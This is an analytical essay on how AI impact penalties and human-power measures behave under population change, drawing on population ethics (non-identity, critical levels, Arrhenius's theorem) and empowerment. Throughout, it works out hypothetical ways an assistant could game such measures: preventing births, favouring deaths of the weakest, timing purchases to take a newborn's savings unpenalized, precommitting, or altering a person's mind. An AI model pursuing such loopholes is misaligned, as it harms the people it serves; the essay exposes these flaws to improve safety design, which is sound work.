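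Under the average, Cara's birth is good if she has more than 2 bits and bad if she has less. Ben's death changes nothing when his score equals Ann's. If he had only 1 bit, his death would raise the average from 1.5 to 2. Blackorby and colleagues point out that average well-being, applied to a single period, likewise favors painlessly killing anyone below the average, as long as nobody else is affected. They avoid this by scoring whole lives. A killing then shortens a life without changing how many people have lived, so the average no longer favors it.

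The remedy doesn't transfer to power as easily. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider combining each person's power over time before combining people. Their formula for a lifetime adds a term for powerlessness at every moment, just as $P$ adds one for every person, so if the count stops at death, a longer life scores lower. With negligible discounting and the remaining exponents set to 1, ten more years at 2 bits give Ben −1.32, and forty more years give him −3.32. If the count continues after his death, someone again has to choose a score for him when he is dead. Heitzig and Potham prefer to combine people first, mostly for practical reasons. For example, a number for the whole population at each moment can serve directly as the AI's reward. They also give later moments less weight. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) found in *Intertemporal Population Ethics* that their model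 of lives with varying lengths and birth dates rules out this kind of discounting.

The minimum depends only on the weakest person. An AI that maximizes it has no reason to create powerful people, but it has a reason to remove the weakest person and to prevent the birth of anyone who would fall below the current minimum. A newborn can attain hardly anything, so the AI has a reason to prevent almost every birth, at least if it looks only at the first few years.

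$P$ lies between a minimum and a head count. As $\xi$ grows, $P/\xi$ approaches the score of the weakest person. For $n$ people with the same score $x$, the formula reduces to

$$P = \xi x - \log_2 n,$$

so with $\xi = 1$, doubling the population costs 1 bit. Eight billion people with 20 bits each, or about a million options, have a $P$ of −12.9. One person left alone on Earth with two options has a $P$ of 1. If the designer strikes off the dead, $P$ goes up whenever anybody dies, however powerful they were, unless the survivors lose enough to offset it. The increase is largest for the least powerful, who are the people the formula is supposed to protect.

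### The critical level

A critical level is the score at which adding one more person, without affecting anyone else, makes things neither better nor worse. For the total, it is 0. For the average, it is the current average. For the minimum, any score at or above the current minimum is a critical level.

$P$ has no finite critical level. A newcomer with score $x$ adds $2^{-\xi x}$ to the sum, and this term approaches zero only as $x$ goes to infinity. Axiom P4 puts the critical level at infinity because it requires that a newcomer leave $P$ unchanged if and only if they are infinitely powerful. Removing Ben therefore has the same effect on $P$ as making him infinitely powerful.

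Heitzig and Potham introduce the axiom P4 to keep the focus on disempowerment, by giving the most powerful people little weight, and none in the limit. In the proof, P4 also makes the formula the same for every population size and removes a constant from each person's term. Such a constant does not affect rankings when the number of people is fixed, but when the number varies, it determines whether births and deaths are good or bad. P4 therefore extends the formula from fixed to varying populations as a by-product, a step that Bossert, Cato and Kamaga describe in *Population ethics with thresholds* as a fundamental challenge for population ethics.

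A designer can put the constant back. With a critical level of $c$ bits, the aggregate becomes

$$V = \sum_h \left(2^{-\xi c} - 2^{-\xi I_h}\right).$$

With $\xi = 1$ and $c = 1$, Ann and Ben contribute 0.25 each. Cara's birth at 3 bits adds 0.375, and Ben's death removes 0.25. The two ways of keeping the list also agree if absent people are entered at $c$, where they contribute nothing. For this household, $V$ gives more sensible results than $P$.

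It also creates problems. $V$ can be zero or negative, so the outer logarithm no longer works, and without it the measure loses axiom P8 and the unit of bits. Somebody also has to choose $c$. At $c = 3$, Ben contributes −0.125, so his death counts as an improvement. At $c = 0$, every extra person with any power raises the total, so the reason to multiply people returns.

A finite level also clashes with the idea behind P5. A delay that affects everyone lowers all scores by the same amount, which could move a newcomer from just above $c$ to just below it. The birth would then count as a loss instead of a gain only because everything in the household takes a little longer. Heitzig and Potham state P5 only for comparisons between the same people. If it also covered populations of different sizes, no fixed finite critical level could satisfy it, which is some reason to favor the infinite one.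 The average avoids this problem because its critical level moves with everyone's scores, but it has a different one.

### Euclid and the independence theorems

Blackorby and colleagues illustrate that problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A parent has a disabled child and can either spend resources on that child or have a second one. If the parent spends the resources on the first child, the parent has a well-being of 6 and the child 5. If the parent has a second child, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who has ever lived is Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's well-being was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two. If it was −10, the average is 1/3 with one child and 1/2 with two. A parent who wanted the higher average would therefore need to know how well Euclid's life went before deciding whether to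 have a second child.

Existence independence rules this out. It requires that the ranking not depend on the scores, or even the existence, of people who are equally well off in both cases. Blackorby and colleagues report that only one family of rules satisfies it together with four basic axioms: raising one person's score is an improvement, the ranking has no sudden jumps, identities don't matter, and a critical level exists. These rules apply an increasing function to each person's score, subtract the function's value at a constant critical level, and add up the results. The 1995 paper derived such rules from a related axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead.

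These are theorems about lists of numbers, so they apply to power as well as to well-being. $V$ belongs to the family. $P$ satisfies existence independence too, because a person the choice doesn't affect, such as Euclid, adds the same term to both totals, but it is outside the family because it has no finite critical level. Existence independence is very useful in practice for an AI. An assistant that instead maximized average power over everyone who had ever lived would have to estimate the power of people who died long ago before deciding whether to book a clinic.

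### The repugnant conclusion in bits

*Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019) quotes Parfit's 1984 claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Most people find this hard to accept, but it follows from adding up well-being.

Adding up power leads to a similar conclusion. Ten billion people with 20 bits each have a total of 200 billion bits, but 350 billion people who cannot act at all have slightly more, at 0.58 bits each. $P$ has the opposite fault, because an extra person never improves it except by making others more powerful.

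Another argument for the repugnant conclusion doesn't start from a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* begins it with a population A, whose members are very well off. Adding people whose lives are worth living surely doesn't make things worse, and this gives A+. Population B has the same people as A+, but all at the same level of welfare, slightly above the A+ average. B is better than A+ in both average welfare and equality, so it must also be better than A. Repeating these steps leads to a huge population with lives barely worth living.

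The leveling step carries over to power and holds under $P$, which rises when power goes up on average and becomes more equal. The step from A to A+ does not hold under $P$. That step is also harder to justify for power than for well-being, because it relies on the added lives being worth living, which a power score doesn't measure. A contented baby scores close to zero, and so might a prisoner in solitary confinement.

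A positive critical level blocks the repugnant conclusion for well-being but leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion, that adding a few people with terrible lives can rank as better than adding many people whose lives are worth living but fall below the critical level. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, calls the name unfair, since people who hold such a view would also regret the terrible lives, but he cannot see how the view could be true. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid both conclusions if it satisfies the basic axioms and existence independence and has no negative critical levels. They also construct a rule that avoids both, using a critical-level sum when average well-being is high, the average when it is in a middle range and the plain total when it is low. That rule gives up existence independence, so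 the parent again needs to know about Euclid.

When they have to choose, they keep independence and accept the sadistic conclusion. One of their reasons is that the conclusion does no damage when some available option puts average well-being above the critical level, because the best option then does so too. This defense fails for $P$ because its critical level is infinite, and no average can exceed that. If one person with a single certain outcome, and so no choice about anything, joins Ann and Ben, $P$ is −0.58. If nine people with eight options each join them instead, $P$ is −0.70, so the formula ranks this addition lower.

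### Arrhenius's theorem

For well-being, there is a proven limit to how much a cleverer formula could improve on the example. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) proves that no ranking of populations meets all of five conditions, each weaker and harder to reject than the conditions in earlier theorems of this kind. The conditions need a line between positive and negative welfare. Power has no obvious line, but a designer could draw one at 1 bit, below which a person lacks even one reliable choice between two outcomes. For power, the conditions are then roughly as follows.

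| Condition | In terms of power | Does $P$ meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian Dominance | Of two equally large populations, one is better if its members are all equal and each has more power than anyone in the other | Yes |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | A slight gain to one person doesn't outweigh large gains to enough others | Yes |
| Non-Elitism | A slight loss to one person at the top is acceptable if it lifts enough weaker people to the same new level | Yes |
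| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of people at some level below the line, adding them is never better than adding people above it, however many | No |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of very powerful people is at least as good as adding certain very weak people plus any number just above the line | Yes |

$P$ fails Weak Non-Sadism because the terms for people above the line add up without limit, so a large enough group of moderately powerful people always adds more to the tally than any fixed group of powerless people. Total well-being fails Weak Quality Addition instead, because enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any amount of suffering.

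Once somebody has drawn a line for power, the proof works for power as it does for well-being, so every way of combining power scores violates at least one condition. How much a violation matters is less clear. A life below the welfare line is bad for the person living it. Every newborn is below any plausible line for power, but hardly anybody would compare a newborn to a person in torment. Violating Weak Non-Sadism is therefore a less serious fault in a measure of power than in a measure of well-being. The more serious fault of $P$ is that it counts every birth as a loss, and a finite critical level would fix that without contradicting the theorem.

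Some people reject the conditions even for well-being. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that gains for people who are already doing well can outweigh somebody else's negative welfare. The essay rejects such trades as immoral and so does not see the theorems as a threat. Axiom P7 also forbids some trades, but only between two equally powerful people. It still allows gains to several people to outweigh one person's loss. With $\xi = 1$, for example, $P$ rises if Ben goes from two options to one while two other people each go from two to five.

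Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, took Arrhenius's results to be a practical problem for any AI that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He expected similar conflicts over freedom, knowledge and fairness, which had been studied less mathematically. He thought learning the objective from human choices would not help, because those choices contain the same conflicts. He thought it would not help either to combine the competing objectives with a soft minimum, a function that gives most weight to whichever input is lowest. $P$ is a soft minimum over people instead of objectives, and it doesn't avoid these conflicts either.

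Eckersley proposes letting the AI's objective leave some comparisons open. He proves that if the conditions form a cycle, in which each ranks one population at least as high as the next until the last leads back to the first, at least two of them must be left uncertain. Leaving comparisons open represents the uncertainty more accurately, but the AI still has to choose what to do. It could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random or look for an option that is clearly better, but Eckersley finds none of these ideal. Ann and Ben's assistant could leave Cara's birth unranked, but it would still have to decide whether to pay the clinic.

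## Comparing worlds that contain different people

A measure doesn't have to total everyone's scores in each world before comparing the worlds. It can instead compare people one at a time, as Yang and colleagues do for their bystander, and add up the losses afterward. If $I_i$ is person $i$'s power in the actual world and $I_i^0$ is the same person's power in the baseline, the penalty is

$$L = \sum_i \max\big(I_i^0 - I_i,\, 0\big).$$

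Comparing worlds person by person prevents one person's gain from offsetting another's loss. But each term in the comparison requires the same person to exist in both worlds, and an AI can break that condition through actions less drastic than paying for a fertility clinic.

### How a short delay changes who is born

Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. The movement eventually alters the weather, the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a child with different genes is born. They conclude that an impact measure should consider only effects that the AI can predict.

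The chain of causes can be much shorter. A drive to the supermarket slightly speeds up or slows down other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, point out that about 200 million sperm compete to fertilize the egg, so a few milliseconds can change which one does. They estimate that an act that affects the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives has probably changed a conception. A single drive may not change one, but there is a significant risk that it will, and any new person goes on to disturb other conceptions.

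Ignoring unpredictable effects is only a partial solution. If the assistant moves Ann's clinic appointment by two months, it can predict that she will have a different child, even though it can't predict which one.

Derek Parfit showed why this matters with what philosophers call the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one of his cases, in which the mother has a condition that doctors can't treat but that always disappears within two months. Suppose Ann has such a condition, and it would limit what a child conceived now could ever do. Without the assistant, she would wait and have a daughter, Dora, who would grow up to have 5 bits of power. Instead, the assistant books the first free appointment, and Ann has Cara, who grows up to have 3 bits.

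The assistant seems to have done something wrong, but it is hard to say to whom. Waiting would not have given Cara a better life, because Dora would have been born in her place. Dora doesn't exist and has lost nothing. Parfit makes the same point about a society that uses up its resources, so that life is much worse two centuries later. The policy has also changed who is alive by then, so none of those people can say that it made them worse off.

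### Four rules

The formula for $L$ gives an answer once the designer decides who counts and how to handle a missing score. The table shows the penalty, in bits, under four rules. Ann and Ben have 2 bits each, and anyone who dies stays on the list at 0 bits. In the second case, Ann is already pregnant, and the assistant spills a solvent that will later harm Cara.

| Who counts | Cara (3) is born instead of Dora (5) | The spill cuts Cara from 3 to 1 | Ben (2) dies and Cara (3) is born | Cara (3) is never conceived |
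| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who exist in both worlds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone, with the absent at 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| People alive when the AI decides | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Scores without names | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

For the last rule, the designer sorts the scores in each world from highest to lowest, adds zeros to the shorter list, and compares highest with highest, second with second and so on.

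### People who exist in both worlds

The first and third rules are person-affecting views, which hold that a person's welfare matters differently depending on when, or in which outcomes, that person exists. Jan Narveson summarized the idea by saying that we favor "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". The zeros in the last column fit this slogan, because few people would say that somebody has lost 3 bits if Ann decides against having a child.

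The first rule also gives zero when Cara replaces Dora, and the same reasoning gives worse results on a larger scale. *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) describes a choice between a future in which everyone has an excellent life and one in which entirely different people have hellish lives. If people alive today fare equally well either way, a rule that counts only those who exist in both futures rates the two futures equally.

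Some philosophers accept the verdict on Cara and Dora. David Boonin argues that people condemn such choices out of habit, because low well-being is normally a sign that somebody has been made worse off, and here it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that philosophers who clearly distinguish low well-being from being made worse off still think it wrong to use up the resources.

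Others change how people are matched. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* distinguishes narrow views, which match each person only with themselves across outcomes, from wide views, which also pair up the people left over. A wide view pairs Cara with Dora and gives a loss of 2 bits, which seems right. But most wide views pair as many people as possible, which is risky if the measure includes only people alive at a given moment. If Ben dies and Cara is born, Ben is left over in one world and Cara in the other, so the rule pairs them and the measure doesn't count his death. Philosophers avoid this by comparing everyone who ever lives, so that Ben is still paired with himself. A designer would likewise have to keep dead people in the comparison.

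Neither reply helps if the assistant mistreats a child whom it also brings into existence. Suppose it pays the clinic and, as part of the same plan, spends the savings meant for Cara's schooling, which leaves her with 1 bit instead of 3. She isn't in the baseline, so the first rule gives no penalty, even though the assistant could have paid the clinic and left the savings alone. To fix this, we can compare what Cara gets with the most she would have got under any available option, which gives a loss of 2 bits.

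Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, examine theories built on this idea, which they call harm-avoidance theories. In choices about whom to create, these theories condemn an act only if it makes someone worse off than another option would have, or creates a life that is bad in absolute terms. The simplest version minimizes total harm, and it goes wrong in a case due to Jacob Ross. Put in terms of Cara and a possible brother, with numbers for well-being instead of power, the options are:

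- Cara alone, at 1;
- Cara and her brother, both at 10;
- Cara at −2,000 and her brother at 1,000.

The first option does 9 units of harm, because Cara could have had 10. The second does 990, because her brother could have had 1,000. The third does 2,010. Minimizing harm therefore requires choosing the first option, although the second is better for Cara and gives her brother a good life.

Michael McDermott replies that the brother cannot reasonably object to the second option, because the only option better for him does more harm in total. This makes the second option permissible. With other numbers, though, McDermott's theory allows someone to create one person with a bad life when that person and another could both have had good lives. Campbell and Kaczmarek prove that every harm-avoidance theory has this fault or a comparable one.

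If the measure compares Cara with the best available option, an AI assistant can also shrink the penalty by making sure in advance that the best option isn't available.

### A score for the absent

Giving absent people a score of zero makes every comparison possible. The philosopher Melinda Roberts defends this rule by arguing that someone who doesn't exist has no properties, and therefore has zero well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this contradictory, because having zero well-being is itself a property.

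John Broome has a more general argument against comparing existence with non-existence. If it were better for Cara to live than never to have lived, then it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But then there would have been no Cara for it to be worse for. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the first step. "Better for" relates a person and two states of affairs, and it holds only if the person exists. Cara does exist, so her life can be better for her than non-existence. If she had never existed, the relation could not have held, so her non-existence would not have been worse for her.

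To compare such worlds without giving absent people a score, they suggest asking what Cara's guardian angel would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer a good life to none, and none to a bad one. This is a sensible test for well-being, but it helps little with $L$, because we can't tell from a power score whether Cara's life is good. $L$ also counts only losses, and the loss would have to be Dora's, but she is absent, so things are worse for nobody.

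If a designer still used zeros for convenience, the penalties would be enormous. Suppose the assistant's drive to the supermarket eventually replaces 1,000 future people with 1,000 others, and each person in either group has 20 bits of power. $L$ adds a penalty of 20,000 bits for the missing people and gives no credit for their replacements. Doing nothing has no penalty because it is the baseline.

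MacAskill and Mogensen reach a similar result in ethics. Most non-consequentialists hold that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit. Almost any act causes and prevents many harms that nobody can foresee, so this view seems to imply that people should do as little as possible. They argue that the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future. Giving an AI that duty would conflict with the purpose of an impact measure, which designers add to keep the AI from remaking the world.

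Another option is to average over the AI's uncertainty before looking for losses. Any particular future person is about as unlikely to exist after the drive as without it, so the expected losses are almost zero. MacAskill and Mogensen test this kind of reasoning on a town that considers buying a self-driving ambulance. The ambulance will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town may have better prospects with the ambulance than without it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still shouldn't use it. A penalty on expected losses would not count against using it.

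### People alive when the AI decides

Presentism, which counts only people who are alive now, is the easiest rule to apply because the assistant can find out who they are. It has the worst result in the second column of the table. Cara will be born whether or not the assistant spills the solvent, and a spill would make her worse off. But under presentism, unlike under the first rule, the spill carries no penalty because she hasn't been born yet.

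The best argument for the rule is that it protects the living from being outnumbered by possible people. Thornley compares two donations of $4,500. One saves a child from malaria and adds about 70 years of good life. The other raises the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds 700 years in expectation. Thornley rejects person-affecting views, but says the most natural way to resist the argument for the second donation is to object that the extra years would go almost entirely to people who need never exist. An AI that gave possible people full weight could use a similar argument to justify taking a great deal from Ann and Ben. But the first rule gives much of the same protection without ignoring a child who is due next week.

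### Scores without names

Comparing scores without regard to who has which score gives the most natural answer for Cara and Dora, a loss of 2 bits. *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2006) uses a test of this kind for a fixed population. An option fails if some alternative would be better for somebody and worse for nobody after the scores are reassigned among people.

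In the third column, Ben dies and Cara is born with more power than he had, yet the measured loss is zero. The loss is also zero if the assistant swaps all of Ann's abilities with Ben's while both are alive, because the sorted list stays the same.

Defenders can say that identity is what deserves suspicion. Thornley has some sympathy for the argument that we can only stipulate answers to questions of personal identity, not discover them, and that moral obligations can't depend on a stipulation. Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that someone can accept a ranking of outcomes and still hold that other moral constraints limit how far to act on it. A designer could therefore compare scores without names and handle Ben's case by separately forbidding the assistant to kill. But applying that rule requires recognizing that Ben in particular is gone, so the designer still needs names.

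Adding zeros to the shorter list also brings back the problem of what score to give people who don't exist.

### A plan that fails overnight

Suppose Ann is due to give birth on Monday night. The assistant counts only people alive when it decides, and it subtracts 1 point for each bit of loss. It considers a plan with three steps.

1. On Monday, it pays a fee worth 0.1 points to release the savings for Cara's schooling.
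2. On Monday night, Cara is born.
3. On Tuesday, it spends the savings on a new car. This earns 1 point and lowers Cara's later power from 3 bits to 1.

On Monday, Cara doesn't count, so the plan is worth 0.9 points and the assistant pays the fee. On Tuesday she does count, so buying the car would earn 1 point and lose 2. The assistant abandons the plan and has wasted the fee. An assistant that foresees this on Monday has a reason to place a car order that it can't cancel on Tuesday, and would give up almost 0.9 points to be able to do so.

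*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) traces a similar fault in attainable utility preservation to the loophole described earlier, that the AI can lower this penalty by limiting its own options. Resetting the baseline at every step isn't the source. If a penalty depends only on the current and previous states, it is an ordinary reward, and an AI that maximizes an ordinary reward has no reason to constrain its future actions.

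Cara's case has a different cause. The assistant judges the same purchase by one list of people on Monday and by another on Tuesday. The designer can fix this by making the list part of the state, so that each step's penalty covers whoever is alive at that step and the assistant takes Tuesday's penalty into account on Monday. The assistant then has no reason to wait until Tuesday, because it can buy the car on Monday, before Cara is on the list, and incur no penalty.

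The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose the assistant paid for the clinic and the measure counts only people who exist in both worlds. With the initial inaction baseline, in which the assistant has never done anything, Cara is missing from the comparison world on Monday, on Tuesday and when she is forty. The measure consistently excludes her, but this lets the assistant take her savings, and later her house, without penalty. A list of people drawn up when the assistant was switched on has the same effect.

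With the stepwise baseline, Cara is in both worlds from conception onward, so the measure protects her for the rest of her life. The verdict still changes, but at conception instead of birth. Before paying the clinic, the assistant can approve a plan to spend her savings, even though it will later reject the same plan. The stepwise baseline still seems better for a household assistant, since the initial baseline would fail with the first child born after the assistant arrived. The initial baseline would take longer to fail for strangers. MacAskill and Mogensen expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone an act affects also exists because of it.

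Wide matching can judge the same outcome differently depending on whether the choices that produce it are made together or separately. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy, whose life is barely good, and pulling the second prevents the birth of Bobby, whose life would be wonderful. If the levers are tied together, the choice is between Amy and Bobby, and a wide view forbids pulling them. If the levers are separate, each pull on its own seems permissible, because on a wide view nobody has to create a happy person.

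The stepwise baseline scores each action separately. Suppose the assistant could arrange for Cara to be born this year and then cancel the appointment that would have led to Dora next year. The penalty is 2 bits if this is scored as a single choice between the two children, but zero if it is scored as two steps, because at the second step Cara is in both worlds and nobody is left to pair with Dora.

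A defender of wide views can appeal to resolute choice, the policy of choosing a permissible plan at the start and sticking to it. The assistant would then have to remember Cara's birth when it decides about Dora. Thornley objects that the earlier choice makes no difference to anyone the later one affects. Resolute choice also means that if Ann and Ben replaced their assistant between the two births, and the new one had no record of the first decision, it would reach a different verdict about Dora than the old one would have.

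## Changing what a person can do, perceive or want

Ann's brain surgery doesn't change the list of agents, but it may change what she can do, what she notices, how she decides or what she wants. A drug, an injury, a training course or ten years of growing up can also cause any of these changes.

### Four kinds of change

The table is based on a model that fixes Ann's possible actions, possible inputs and decision rule in advance. The state of the world can still include the fact that something has happened to her.

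| What changes | Example | What the fixed model records | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action set | Ann loses her speech, and an implant later lets her type by thinking | Speaking, which now has no effect | Typing by thought, so the text on the screen seems to come from nowhere |
| Perception set | She loses her sight, and an implant later lets her sense magnetic north | The input "dark" in every room | The new sense and every choice she bases on it |
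| Policy | A drug makes her impulsive | The decisions she would have made without the drug | Her extra mistakes |
| Goals | A drug takes away her wish to travel | Nothing, if the model treats all possible goals alike | That she no longer wants what she wanted before |

Losing an ability is easier to represent than gaining one. The designer can leave a lost action on the list of possible actions and give it no effect, but a new action has no entry unless the designer included spares.

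How to classify a change depends on how finely the designer describes actions. If an action is one movement of a finger, Ann could play a Chopin waltz before her first piano lesson, and the lessons changed only her policy. If "play the waltz" is an action, the lessons enlarged her action set. Policy and goals are also hard to tell apart by watching someone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a program that infers people's goals from their behavior may conclude that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose.

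### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which uses actions and outcomes but no goals. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and what happens later. Engineers use channel capacity to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. Here, Ann's action is the message and the later state of the world is what arrives:

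$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \mathrm{MI}(A; S').$$

As in Yang and colleagues' bystander score, $\mathrm{MI}(A; S')$ is the mutual information between her action $A$ and the later state $S'$, measured here in bits. It depends on how often she takes each action, and the formula uses the frequencies $p(a)$ that maximize it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that in a deterministic setting, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events.

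Suppose Ann is in a hospital bed with four buttons. One switches on the lamp, one switches on the radio, one opens the blind and one tilts the bed. You can tell which button she pressed by looking at the room, so her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A second radio button would give her five actions but still four outcomes, so her empowerment would stay at 2 bits. If she were sedated, the room would look the same whatever she tried, and her empowerment would be 0. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the same condition for zero empowerment.

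A partial loss falls in between. Suppose an injury gives Ann a tremor, so that half the time she hits the button after the one she wants, wrapping around from the last button to the first. Her empowerment drops to 1 bit, as if she had two buttons that always worked. She can achieve this by aiming only for the first and third buttons, because those two choices never produce the same result.

In *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, the channel ends at the agent's own sensors instead of the state of the world. If Ann goes blind, she can still hear the radio and feel the bed tilt, but she can't distinguish the effect of the lamp from that of the window blind. That leaves her with three distinguishable results, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, while the version based on the state of the room still gives 2 bits. The designer can also choose which parts of the world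 the sensor covers, as in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026). A measure of people's losses should probably use the person's own senses, since otherwise the AI may receive no penalty for blinding someone.

Neither version measures changes in how Ann decides. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the channel counts the actions an agent could take, whether or not it takes them. If a drug leaves Ann able to press the buttons but too apathetic to do so, she keeps her 2 bits. If actions are finger movements, piano lessons add no bits, because she could already make those movements.

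Empowerment also counts differences that nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three moves. A robot can either let the person operate seven switches but block every route to a goal, or freeze the switches and open the routes. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each move, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. With the routes open, histories differ only in which goal the person reaches and when, if at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore offers the switches, even though the person then can't reach any of the goals. By the same measure, an operation that took away Ann's use of her legs but let her control seven lights by thought could count as an improvement.

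Surgery could also cross two nerves, so that Ann reaches left when she means to reach right. The channel carries as much information as before, but she gets the wrong thing every time until she relearns the movement. In a similar example, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues swap the results of pursuing two goals. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal both before and after the swap, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero.

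Such cases are extreme. To compare the measures in ordinary ones, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, then ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal-based power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. These environments had no worthless switches or crossed wires, so the correlation probably overstates how well empowerment tracks goal-based power.

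### A lamp and two doors

Heitzig and Potham's measure, which counts the goals a person could attain and how reliably, registers a loss of perception that empowerment can miss. Suppose Ann is in a room with two doors. One leads out and the other leads into a closet that locks behind her. Each door is equally likely to be the way out, and a lamp shows which one it is. The only goals on the list are the two end states, being outside and being in the closet. With the exponent $\zeta = 2$ and negligible discounting, her power is

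$$\log_2(1^2 + 1^2) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

if she can see the lamp, because she can reliably bring about either result. If she can't see it, she has to guess, and her power is

$$\log_2\left(\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2\right) = -1 \text{ bit}.$$

In both cases she can walk through the same two doors, only one of which leads out. Her empowerment, measured at the state of the world, is therefore 1 bit each time, as long as the designer scores the room as it really is.

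Heitzig and Potham use this symmetry to argue for $\zeta = 2$. If a person can choose among $k$ outcomes, the score is $\log_2 k$. If chance alone picks one of the $k$, the score is $-\log_2 k$. But a negative score conflicts with their requirement that every state fulfill at least one goal. If being in the room is also a goal, Ann's score is about 1.58 bits when she can see the lamp and 0.58 when she can't. Adding that goal reduces the measured loss from blindness from 2 bits to 1.

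The main version of the measure can't represent this loss directly, because it makes each person's policy depend on the true state of the world, as if everyone could see everything. A supplement to the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham gives a version with limited perception. In that version, Ann's policy depends on her goal and her memory, which is the sequence of all her inputs so far. An assistant using it can recover the whole loss by telling Ann which door the lamp indicates, so it has a reason to share information.

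The supplement also has to account for uncertainty about what Ann has noticed. If there is an even chance that she saw the lamp, her effective number of goals is either 2 or 1/2. With $\xi = 1$, her powerlessness is then 1/2 or 2 respectively, and the formula averages these to get 1.25, equivalent to −0.32 bits. Averaging the number of goals first would give 0.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham say that averaging powerlessness makes the robot more averse to people being uncertain about the state of the world.

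This version cannot shorten a memory, because it only adds each new input to the end of the sequence. If surgery or dementia made Ann forget the last ten years, the model would still include those years in her memory. The designer could imitate amnesia by giving her a policy that ignores old inputs, but that would represent a loss of memory as a change in how she decides.

### Making Ann more rational

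In the 2025 model by Heitzig and Potham, a person acts partly from habit and partly from deliberation, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how rational the deliberation is. At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random, and at high $\beta$, the person nearly always picks the best action for the goal. The value of $\beta$ may depend on the state of the world, and Heitzig and Potham note that this gives the robot an incentive to seek states where $\beta$ is higher. They list improving human cognition among the things the robot should have a reason to do.

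For a person who faces $k$ options, each leading to a different goal, their formula for power without habits and with $\zeta = 2$ is

$$\log_2\left(k \left(\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}\right)^2\right).$$

The fraction is the probability that the person picks the right option. If an operation raised Ann's $\beta$ from 1 to 3, her power, in bits, would change as follows.

| Options | Before surgery ($\beta = 1$) | After surgery ($\beta = 3$) |
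| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | −0.15 | 1.60 |
| 19 | −1.61 | 2.40 |

If Ann has four options, the assistant can increase her power by at most about 0.24 bits without changing her, by removing two of the options so that she makes fewer mistakes. Operating on her would increase it by 1.74 bits, about seven times as much. An assistant that maximizes her power therefore has a much stronger reason to change Ann than to change her options.

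A penalty that counts only losses does not by itself give the assistant a reason to operate on Ann. But it doesn't penalize the surgery either, and it lets Ann's gain offset other losses. The assistant could operate on her and then remove two of her four options. Her score would still rise from −0.15 to 0.86 bits, so the penalty would be zero.

Habits also affect a person's measured power. Suppose Ann has four options and deliberates perfectly, but half the time she acts from habit and takes the first option. She attains the first goal for certain and each of the others half the time, which gives her $\log_2 1.75 \approx 0.81$ bits of power. Removing the habit raises her power to 2 bits, even if the habit is stopping to help a neighbor. The neighbor's loss might outweigh Ann's gain in the total over everybody, but the habit only lowers Ann's own score.

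The assistant could also make Ann look more rational without making her so. Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating $\beta$ from observations and cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. An AI that only raises the estimate gets the same credit as one that improves her thinking. They do warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of human behavior could lead to wishful thinking.

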